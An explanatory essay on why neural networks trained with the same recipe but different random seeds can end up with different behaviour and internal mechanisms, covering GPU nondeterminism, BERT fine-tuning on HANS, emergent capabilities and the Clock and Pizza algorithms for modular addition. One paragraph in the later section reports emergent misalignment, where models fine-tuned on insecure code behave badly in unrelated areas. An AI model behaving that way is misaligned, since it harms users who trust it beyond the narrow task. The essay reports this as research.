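# Explaining mechanism types and single trained networks when outcomes vary by random seed

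## Training runs, random seeds and two kinds of explanation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is an automatic procedure that starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Because the starting weights and some later steps are random, two training runs with the same code, data and settings can produce different networks, which sometimes solve the same task by different internal computations. This poses a problem for a natural way of explaining a network, which is to describe how training produced it. If the same procedure with different random numbers would have produced a different network, it is unclear what that description explains.

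### What happens in a training run

A training recipe is everything people decide before training starts, except the random numbers. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list what programmers typically specify: the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, how the units connect, the function each unit applies to its input, the loss function, and the learning algorithm with its settings. The recipe also includes the training data. A run is one execution of the recipe.

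The run begins by filling the weights with random values. The program then takes a batch, a small group of training examples, computes the network's outputs for it, and scores them with the loss function, which returns a single number that is larger the worse the outputs are. Next it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The learning algorithm, or optimizer, shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

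*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* *g*ₜ

where *w*ₜ stands for all the weights after *t* steps, *g*ₜ for the gradient on the current batch, and *η* for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with new batches, often many thousands of times. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind, so a small early difference can affect everything after it.

The training recipe doesn't specify how the network will solve its task. Kästner and Crook distinguish the architecture that programmers specify from the learned structure that emerges during training. A network's mechanism, the organized internal computation that produces its outputs, is part of the learned structure. Researchers have to study the trained network to find it, much as a physiologist studies an organ.

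### What the seed fixes

Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) lists where training uses these numbers: setting the initial weights, sorting the data into batches, and operations such as dropout, which sets randomly chosen outputs inside the network to zero during training. Changing the seed changes all of these together, unless the programmer gives each its own generator.

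In practice "the seed" is a simplification. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) describes a set-up that needed three seeds before its random numbers repeated, two for the training library TensorFlow and one for the numerical library NumPy. Even one seed in one generator may not behave the same everywhere. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* compared five graphics processors and found that a standard random-integer function gave identical results on all of them for arrays of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961 the oldest processor diverged from the rest. (The fix was to generate long arrays in shorter pieces and join them.)

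### Why one seed can give two networks

Two runs on the same machine may end with different weights even when all the random numbers repeat. For this reason, *mlf-core* (2021), a software framework for reproducible training, treats setting every seed as necessary but not sufficient.

The cause is rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits for each number, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, a common format that keeps about seven significant digits. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0, because the 10⁻⁶ is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10⁸ from 10⁸ first and then adding 10⁻⁶ gives the correct answer, 10⁻⁶.

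Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most training, split a long sum among many units that work in parallel. Qiang and colleagues describe this process in attention, the part of a language model that relates positions in a text to one another. Each group of processing threads computes its share of a gradient and adds it to a running total as soon as it finishes. The finishing order varies from run to run, which changes the rounding and therefore the last digits of the gradient. The next training step starts from slightly different weights.

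Some training software times several algorithms for an operation and picks the fastest, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists this automatic selection as another known source of variation. Different processor designs also divide the same work differently, as *Verde* (2025) points out, so a result that repeats on one machine may not repeat on another.

In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect by training a small network 1,000 times to sort 2,708 scientific publications into seven classes. They kept the inputs identical and let only the order of additions vary in one operation, which sums entries of an array. All 1,000 runs ended with different weights but similar losses. The variation disappeared when they used a deterministic version of that operation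 both to train the network and to run it.

When the team varied only the training and kept the later use of the networks deterministic, the outputs differed by an average of about four parts in a million, which gives no reason to think that any two of these networks worked differently. But this was a two-layer network after only ten passes through its data. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that runs which differ only in effects of this size can produce meaningfully different models, and that a retrained model can get individual examples wrong that its predecessor got right. Rounding differences can therefore grow into differences in behaviour, but different weights alone are no evidence that this has happened.

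Engineers can remove the variation by forcing the additions into a fixed order, but this slows training because some processing units sit idle while they wait. Qiang and colleagues measured a loss of up to 37.9 per cent in speed for the gradient computation in FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program. The slowdown has been shrinking. *FoldAttention* (2026) presents a deterministic method that brings a full training step of a language model with a billion weights within 0.5 per cent of the speed of nondeterministic programs. Yang and colleagues report that the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a frontier language model, made its training deterministic from end to end. However, PyTorch, a common training library, guarantees repeatable results only within one release of the software on one platform.

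The training recipe and seed together determine the final network, down to the last bit, if the recipe specifies deterministic operations, the software version and the hardware. If it does not specify all of these, the same seed can produce different networks.

### Etiological and constitutive explanation

Philosophers of science have a broad notion of mechanism that suits networks well. On the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a phenomenon's mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for it. In 1984 Wesley Salmon distinguished two ways of placing something in the causal structure of the world. An etiological explanation describes the causal history that led to it, while a constitutive explanation describes the parts that underlie it and their present organization.

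Siegel and Craver (2023) use the kidney as an example in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. Kidneys regulate the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood. An etiological explanation of this describes how a kidney develops in the embryo or how natural selection shaped it. A constitutive explanation describes how its filtering bodies and looped tubes work together now. Siegel and Craver describe the pair as "from before and from within". The two explanations are compatible, and someone who knows one may know nothing of the other.

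Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly look for constitutive explanations of networks. Kästner and Crook describe a case in which Chris Olah and colleagues studied how certain units in InceptionV1, an image classification network, detect curves. Olah's team traced a circuit of roughly 50,000 weights through five early layers. Units near the input respond to edges at particular angles, and later units combine these responses into rudimentary lines, then into lines and simple curves, and finally into full curves. To check this account, a team member set the weights of a curve detector by hand on the same plan, and its responses to the same images closely resembled the original's. This is good evidence about how the circuit works, but it doesn't show how training produced the circuit.

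An etiological explanation of a network would start from that training. CLIP, an image model, has units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so it can classify an apple with the label "phone" stuck on it as a phone. CLIP plausibly has such units because it was trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet, and they are useful for that task. Kästner and Crook report both the units and the task, but they do not test whether the task produced the units. Testing this would require changing the training task and seeing whether the units still appear.

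Child development is the standard example closest to this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts the question of how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives with the question of how people store such memories. A developmental question is about the end stage of a process, and a trained network is the end stage of its training run.

An etiological explanation may need very little history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can cite a single factor that made the difference, such as smoking in a case of lung cancer, and leave out the process in between. Constitutive explanations cannot be shortened this way, because they have to reveal some of the internal organization.

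Either kind of explanation has to specify exactly which fact it explains, which philosophers call the explanandum, because the same law can help explain one fact but not another. Siegel and Craver imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, *pV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Together with the hair dryer, it helps to explain why the balloon popped, because with less heat the gas would have expanded less. But the law doesn't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that regularity in mathematical form. That explanation has to come from the motion of molecules.

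### Seventy runs and thirty

A few symbols make it easier to keep the possible explananda apart.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R* | a training recipe |
| *s* | a seed |
| *T*(*R*,*s*) | the trained network that results from recipe *R* with seed *s* |
| *M*(*T*(*R*,*s*)) | the mechanism type of that network |
| *P*_R(*m*) | the share of seeds for which *R* yields mechanism type *m* |

*T*(*R*,*s*) denotes a single network only if *R* includes deterministic operations and a fixed machine and software version; assume that it does. A mechanism type is a class of mechanisms that count as the same under some stated criterion, and a particular network is an instance of its type. If *S* is the set of all available seeds, then

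*P*_R(*m*) = (number of seeds *s* in *S* with *M*(*T*(*R*,*s*)) = *m*) ÷ (number of seeds in *S*)

The values of *P*_R for all the types together make up the recipe's outcome distribution.

Suppose a recipe trains a small network to say which of two whole numbers is larger. A researcher runs it with 100 seeds, and all 100 networks answer every test question correctly. Correct answers do not show how a network arrives at them. Many algorithms can solve the same task, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* is a common motive for studying network internals. The researcher therefore examines the weights. In 70 networks she finds mechanism A, which compares the numbers digit by digit from the left and stops at the first difference. The other 30 have mechanism B, which subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign of the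 result.

The 100 runs only give an estimate of *P*_R. If she drew the seeds at random, any true share for A between about 61 and 79 per cent would fit her count reasonably well. For simplicity, we assume the true shares are 0.7 and 0.3.

One of the 30 networks came from seed 17. The researcher can explain constitutively how it works by identifying which units hold the first number, which hold the second, and which weights carry out the subtraction. A colleague who then asks, "But why B?" could mean any of three things.

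He may want to know why this network has B when most networks from the same recipe have A. The fact to be explained is then *M*(*T*(*R*,17)) = B, which concerns only one network.

Or he may be asking why the split is 70 to 30 rather than, say, 95 to 5. The fact to be explained is then that *P*_R(A) = 0.7 and *P*_R(B) = 0.3. This is a fact about the recipe, and the network from seed 17 is no more relevant to it than the network from any other seed.

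Or he may be puzzled that B can arise at all, and ask how weights that began as random numbers and moved only in small steps along a gradient could end up carrying out a subtraction. He could ask this just as well if B had turned up in three runs out of 100, or in one.

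## How much behaviour differs between runs that differ only in seed

The 70–30 split between mechanisms A and B is invented, and finding out which mechanism a real network has takes a lot of work. Testing how a network behaves is much easier, so most of the evidence about seeds concerns behaviour. Networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds often score almost the same on new examples from the training distribution (in-distribution generalization) but very differently on examples from another distribution (out-of-distribution generalization).

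### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers adapt it to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times. Every run started with the same BERT weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small layer on top of BERT that gives the answer.

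The task was natural language inference, in which a network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it, or doing neither. For instance, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The 100 networks were trained on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, and all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on its development set, which has 9,815 pairs not used in training. On average, two networks gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of these pairs, and there were 526 pairs that all 100 got wrong.

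But a network can do well on MNLI by using shortcuts. One is the lexical overlap heuristic, which is to predict that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. A network using it would wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". HANS, a test set that McCoy and two colleagues had built earlier, targets this shortcut and two related ones. It contains pairs for which the shortcuts give the right answer and pairs for which they give the wrong one. Each pair has two possible answers, entailment or non-entailment, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

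Nearly all the networks did well where the shortcuts gave the right answer. They differed most on pairs where lexical overlap is misleading, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which swap subject and object.

| Test (100 networks) | Lowest score (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 0.5 |
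| HANS: subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| HANS: prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| HANS: relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| HANS: conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| HANS: passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last five rows all come from pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The networks differed in how far they relied on this shortcut, not in whether they had learned English syntax. Even the best one got a third of the swapped sentences wrong, and the mean accuracy of 19 per cent is far below chance, so most of the networks must have followed the shortcut most of the time. With passives, networks from every seed relied on it almost completely.

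McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine where a run ends up. They didn't test this, though later work on loss surfaces found that such fine-tuned models fall into clusters. They also expected more variation from repeating BERT's pretraining as well as the fine-tuning.

### Two rules for forming a question

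Earlier studies had found similar variation in artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues mention one by Weber and colleagues (2018), who trained 50 networks. All of them scored above 99 per cent in-distribution, but their scores on one out-of-distribution test ranged from close to 0 to over 90 per cent. In another study, Liška and colleagues (2018) trained 5,000 networks to combine lookup tables. Most failed on new combinations, but a few succeeded.

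A task from linguistics makes it easier to see what the networks do differently. English speakers turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question by moving "does" to the front. Two simple rules would produce this. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule, which is correct, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the hierarchical rule gives a question that starts with "Do", and the linear rule gives one that starts with "Don't".

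McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on questions for which a linear rule and a hierarchical rule give the same result, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. They trained 100 networks of each architecture, with seeds that set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In one architecture, a simple recurrent network with a form of attention, the share of test questions with the correct first word ranged from 17 to 90 per cent. Almost all the other questions began with the word that the linear rule predicts. So the lowest-scoring network mostly followed the linear rule and the highest-scoring one mostly followed the hierarchical rule, although the training data favoured neither.

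The seed mattered less for networks built from LSTM units, another kind of recurrent network. Their median was 5 per cent or less under all three types of attention tested, so at least half of the networks in each group followed the linear rule almost every time.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, gave the same task to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They trained 80 networks from scratch for each setting, with different initial weights and data order. Besides the ambiguous questions, the training data contained statements that the network had to copy unchanged. Some of these had a clause in the middle of the main clause, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which encourages the hierarchical rule. (Qin and colleagues had already studied the effect of this mix in 2024.)

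When 90 per cent of the copied sentences were of the kind that encourages the hierarchical rule, networks with three layers clustered around 70 per cent correct, and few reached 100 per cent. With six layers the results were bimodal, with most networks scoring 100 per cent and some scoring 0. Nearly every six-layer network applied a single rule consistently, but the seed still affected which rule it was.

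An average can hide this difference completely. One of the two-peaked groups in this experiment had a mean accuracy of 68.8 per cent, close to the typical score of a three-layer network. A typical three-layer network does get about 70 per cent of the questions right, but hardly any network in the two-peaked group does. If every network in that group scored either 0 or 100, the mean would be the percentage of seeds that led to the hierarchical rule, and it would not describe any individual network. Adding the standard deviation would not help much, because "69 plus or minus 46" still doesn't show that there are two peaks.

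### Sudden jumps from gradual changes

Zhao and colleagues were mainly interested in emergent capabilities, abilities that seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. Researchers usually train one model at each size and plot the scores. If outcomes at a given size are bimodal, the plot can show a sudden jump even when the only change is a gradual rise in the probability of a high score.

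Researchers trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each network size. To make the task easier to learn, they had the networks write the answer backwards and gave them hints marking each digit's position. An answer counted only if every digit was correct. They varied either the number of layers, from 1 to 12, or the width of each layer, from 1 to 12 attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer).

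At the smallest sizes, no network could add the longer numbers. A second cluster, made up of successful runs, appeared abruptly once networks had three layers or were two heads wide, and a growing share of runs fell into it as size increased. The mode (the most common score) stayed low at first, then jumped at a larger size. But the share of runs with more than 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs both increased gradually, except between two layers and three.

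The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a share *p* of runs succeed with an average score *a*, and the rest fail with an average score *b*. The overall mean is then

mean = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose that successful runs score about 90 per cent, failed runs score about 0, and a somewhat larger network raises the probability of success from 0.45 to 0.55. The mean score rises from about 40.5 to 49.5 per cent. If the two peaks in the distribution of scores are about equally narrow, the mode jumps from about 0 to 90 per cent, because successes now outnumber failures. A researcher who trains one network of each size has a 30 per cent chance (0.55 × 0.55) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, which looks like a breakthrough, and a 20 per cent chance (0.45 × 0.45) of seeing the reverse.

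Using the same seed number at every size does not solve this problem. Zhao and colleagues point out that one seed produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes, so each point on the curve is in effect a new draw. In a second task, counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size. Seed 93 gave a curve with a sharp jump, and seed 205 gave a nearly straight one.

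The mean counting score first fell and then rose as the networks became wider. The mean among successful runs rose throughout, and the dip came from a temporary fall in the number of runs that succeeded. Someone who saw only the overall mean might try to explain why wider networks count less well, rather than why fewer of them learned to count.

One objection is that the two peaks might come from the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many emergent capabilities are a "mirage" caused by all-or-nothing scores. If a network gets each digit right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get a 40-digit answer entirely right about 67 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit, this falls to 1.5 per cent. A moderate difference between networks could therefore look like a difference between success and failure.

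To check this, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a score that has no threshold. For each test sequence *x* they took the loss *L* on the token (here, roughly, the digit) that the network predicted worst, and then averaged over the test set *X*:

error = (1 ÷ |*X*|) × Σ_{*x* in *X*} max_*i* *L*(*x*_*i*)

This score changes smoothly as the network's predictions improve, but the runs still fell into two clusters, so the threshold can't be the only cause of the clusters. The score does depend entirely on the worst token. The team chose this because errors are rare within a sequence and an ordinary average would hide them.

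### Retraining part of a language model

Fully training a large language model many times with different seeds is too expensive, as *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of uncertainty in model evaluation, also notes. Zhao and colleagues instead took two small open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones that differed between runs. They then trained the whole network further on mixes of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many school and university subjects. They did 80 runs for each mix, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

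With 5 per cent MMLU questions in the mix, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to 0. With 10 per cent, they split into two clusters, one near 0 and one at 25 per cent or more. With more than 20 per cent, all of them scored around 25 per cent or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all reached that level with 10 per cent. The two clusters also appeared in loss as well as accuracy, and a statistical test for more than one peak was significant (*p* < 0.001). The general language-modelling loss of 80 runs formed a single smooth peak, so it could not be used to detect that the runs differed on MMLU.

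MMLU questions have four options, so 25 per cent is the score for guessing. The two clusters therefore differ mostly in whether the models answer in the required format. Some models in the upper cluster had also recovered a little of their earlier knowledge.

This is evidence that different seeds can lead to different outcomes when training a language model, but it doesn't show how much pretraining from scratch would vary. Most of the weights in all these runs came from one pretraining run, which had already given the model the ability being tested. The experiment measured whether a damaged model recovers this ability after brief training on data that the team expected to be insufficient for a full recovery. Pretraining from scratch might vary more, because every layer starts from random weights, or less, because there is far more data and time to learn something as common as a multiple-choice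 format.

### Where the seed makes little difference

On ordinary test data, the differences between seeds are often smaller than they look. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The seed determined the initial weights, the order of the pictures and the random changes to them, such as flipping. The networks averaged 94.42 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test pictures, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart.

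Jordan split the test pictures in half to check whether the difference reflected the quality of the networks. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. Most of the advantage of a "lucky" seed was therefore specific to the particular test pictures.

The explanation is that errors on different pictures are almost independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of the networks recognized one picture and 60.7 per cent recognized another. If the two were independent, 21.97 per cent would recognize both. The actual figure was 21.83 per cent. A network's test score then behaves like the average of *n* tosses of biased coins, one for each picture. If a share *ε*_*i* of the networks get picture *i* wrong, the variance of the score should be

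(1 ÷ *n*²) × Σ_*i* *ε*_*i* (1 − *ε*_*i*)

Any variance beyond this must come from some networks really being better than others. Jordan used this excess to estimate how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. The standard deviation was only 0.033 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.034 points for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Independent errors cannot explain the BERT results on HANS, so those networks really did differ. The formula gives a variance of at most 1/(4*n*), which allows a standard deviation of 17 points only in a test with eight examples or fewer, and HANS has far more.

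Jordan also found larger differences on out-of-distribution tests, but they were still modest. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects, the estimated standard deviation was 0.257 points. This is more than seven times the figure for ordinary photographs but far smaller than the spread on HANS, so seeds may differ little even on an out-of-distribution test.

In-distribution variation is not always small. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task in which the model decides whether two sentences have the same meaning. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 points for BERT-Large, so the larger model's variance was about 100 times higher. Mosbach and colleagues had suggested that starting with a lower learning rate and training for longer would reduce this instability.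 If so, it depends on the training procedure and not just on model size.

Very little has to vary for networks to end up with different errors. When Jordan trained image classifiers for 64 passes through the data and varied only the initial weights, the standard deviation of the test score was 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when everything random varied. In another experiment, he gave two runs the same seed but multiplied a single initial weight in one run by 1.001. After 128 passes, the two networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of the test pictures on average, while networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 per cent. Changing the numerical precision of only the first step had a similar effect, so rounding differences on graphics processors could plausibly matter as much as a new seed when training is long enough.

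### Larger models since 2025

Researchers have since repeated the pretraining of language models under several seeds, and on standard measures the runs look much alike. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports largely stable benchmark scores over fifty runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation in loss of about 0.008 when both initial weights and data order varied, and nearly as much when only one of them did. (There were five runs for each condition, which is too few to say which matters more.)

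Making language models larger may reduce how much they differ between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in seed. During training, the models first became more similar, then less similar, and then slowly more similar again. Larger models went through this last phase faster, and the smallest never reached it.

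Pretraining runs with similar final losses can still respond differently to fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. Only the initial weights and the data order varied, and the final losses were all within a 5 per cent band. They then fine-tuned each network to work out the angle between two lines, each connecting a pair of cities. In each training example the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups.

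The 278 networks scored between 7 and 50 per cent on the mixed examples. Only 15 reached 30 per cent, and 216 did no better than a low baseline. Yet the median network scored 89 per cent on new examples of the kind it had trained on. The scores on the mixed examples formed one large group of poor results with a thin tail of better ones, so the seed can have a strong effect without making the distribution bimodal.

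Yang and Park also fine-tuned language models from the Pythia family, for which ten pretraining runs per size are public. The test required combining two facts that the model had learned separately, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. Scores ranged from 21 to 32 per cent for models with 160 million weights, and from 30 to 54 per cent for those with 410 million. Unlike the Qwen2.5 runs, these runs differed from the start of pretraining. Both Pythia sizes are very small by current standards, and Yang and Park leave open whether the result holds for larger models.

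For models with billions of weights, nearly all the evidence comes from later stages of training, and it is mixed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds. The standard deviation across seeds on a coding benchmark was below 0.5 points for models with 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1 point for models with 7 billion. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena, each in 96 configurations. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap was at least 0.16 in a tenth of the cases.

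Two other studies found more variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the fine-tuning runs differed only in data order and in the starting values of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Scores on a 1,000-question benchmark varied about twice as much between runs as the 3.4 points either way expected from the choice of questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) examines how training on opinions associated with political parties changes the values that models with 7 to 8 billion weights express. The seeds varied data order, LoRA's starting values and the random sampling of answers during reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, the typical standard deviation over three seeds was 0.064 in two of the models. Adding an earlier stage of training on preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.033 and 0.037.

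Seeds also matter for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion weights under several seeds, and only two showed the effect consistently. The other ten may include models that never showed it and models that showed it under only some seeds, so we can't tell from this count how often the seed made the difference.

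Studies with three seeds can easily miss a less common outcome. In one version of the counting task, a quarter of the runs failed. Three runs of that recipe would all succeed 42 per cent of the time (0.75³), and the researcher would see no sign of a second cluster. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73 per cent of the time. A researcher would then need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

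## When two networks count as having different mechanisms

Test scores can show that two networks behave differently, but they can't distinguish mechanisms A and B in the number-comparison example, which give the same answers. Sorting networks by mechanism therefore requires a criterion for when two mechanisms are the same. Researchers disagree about this criterion even for modular addition, one of the simplest and best-studied tasks. Modular addition divides the sum of two numbers by a fixed number, the modulus, and keeps only the remainder. For example, six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12.

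Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that small transformers learn at least two different algorithms for modular addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that both are versions of one algorithm. Their evidence includes the networks that Zhong's team made public, so much of the dispute is about what should count as the same algorithm.

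### The Clock and Pizza algorithms

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The network stores an embedding for each number, a list of values that it learns in training. If *p* is the modulus, two of the directions in this list give the number *t* the position

*E*_*t* = (cos *wt*, sin *wt*), with *w* = 2π*k* ÷ *p*

where *k* is a whole number that determines how far apart successive numbers lie. On an ordinary clock face, *p* is 12 and *k* is 1. Each step is then 30 degrees, which puts 8 at 240 degrees and 6 at 180 degrees.

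The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. 240 plus 180 is 420, which is 60 degrees after a full turn, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it needs the identities

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

sin(*α* + *β*) = sin *α* cos *β* + cos *α* sin *β*

For 8 and 6 these give 0.5 and 0.866, the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score, called a logit, and chooses the highest:

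*Q*(Clock) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The correct answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866.

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. For 8 and 6 this is the point (−0.75, −0.433), which lies inside the circle at 210 degrees, 0.866 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420 degrees, or 60, so the answer is again 2. This works because

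(*E*_*a* + *E*_*b*) ÷ 2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

The midpoint's direction is half the sum of the angles, and doubling it recovers the whole sum. The factor in front may be negative, which moves the midpoint to the opposite side of the centre, but this changes the angle by 180 degrees and doubling turns that into a full circle. All the midpoints for one answer therefore lie on a line through the centre, and the disc divides into slices like a pizza, with two opposite slices for each answer. The scores are

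*Q*(Pizza) = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Clock has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, while Pizza can use just addition and absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*. For the midpoint of 8 and 6, |−0.75| − |−0.433| is 0.317, and the same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.612. These coordinates give an angle of about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is 2. Trained networks combine more terms and get closer to the exact angle. They can easily compute absolute values from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

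Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. 1 lies at 30 degrees and 7 at 210, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the same midpoint, but the correct answers for the three pairs are 8, 10 and 0, so no later step can recover the correct answer from the midpoint. Clock still works for these pairs because it adds the angles. For 1 and 7, 30 plus 210 is 240 degrees, the position of 8.

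Networks avoid this by using several circles with different values of *k*, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network with modulus 59 to one circle, it got only 32.8 per cent of pairs right, compared with 91.4 per cent for three circles. (No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is odd, but nearly opposite ones still get weak scores.) The team also found companion circles with steps twice as large, which separate the pairs that the main circle fails to separate. On a clock face with 60-degree steps, for example, 1 and 7 both lie at 60 degrees and 2 and 8 both lie at 120, so the midpoint of each pair is as far from the centre as possible.

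### Measuring which algorithm a network uses

Zhong and colleagues first compared two transformers, both with modulus 59. In Model A, they held the attention weights constant, so the attention layer could only add. In Model B, the layer learned how much weight to give each input, which lets it multiply values that depend on different inputs, as Clock requires.

They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score for an answer changes when the first number's embedding moves slightly with how it changes when the second one's does:

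*s*_g = (1 ÷ |*S*|) × Σ_{(*a*,*b*,*c*) in *S*} sim(∂*Q*_*abc*/∂*E*_*a*, ∂*Q*_*abc*/∂*E*_*b*)

Here *S* is a sample of 100 combinations of two inputs and an answer, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. In Pizza, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the gradients are equal. Under the Clock formula, the similarity for a pair is cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)), which averages zero over all pairs.

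The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the scores for correct answers, *L*_*ab*. It asks how much these still vary once the difference between the two inputs is held constant:

*q* = [average over all differences *d* of std(*L*_*ab* for pairs with difference *d*)] ÷ std(*L*_*ab* for all pairs)

where std is the standard deviation. In Pizza the correct score depends only on the difference, so *q* should be near 0. The team usually found values from 0 to 0.4 for Pizza and from 0.4 to 1 for Clock.

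Finally, they isolated three circles in the constant-attention network and checked how much of the variation in its scores each formula explained.

| Measure | Constant attention (Model A) | Learned attention (Model B) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Variance explained by the Pizza formula | about 99% | – |
| Variance explained by the Clock formula | about 75% | – |

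This is strong evidence that the constant-attention network uses Pizza. The evidence that the other network uses Clock is weaker, because its gradient symmetricity of 33 per cent is well above the zero that the pure Clock formula would give.

These two networks differ in architecture as well as seed, so comparing them shows that two recipes can lead to different results, but not that one recipe can. Zhong and colleagues also mapped how the result depends on attention strength and network width. They then trained wide networks with full attention and, "after several tries", obtained one with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza. This suggests that architecture alone does not always determine the result, though they give no count of the other tries' results.

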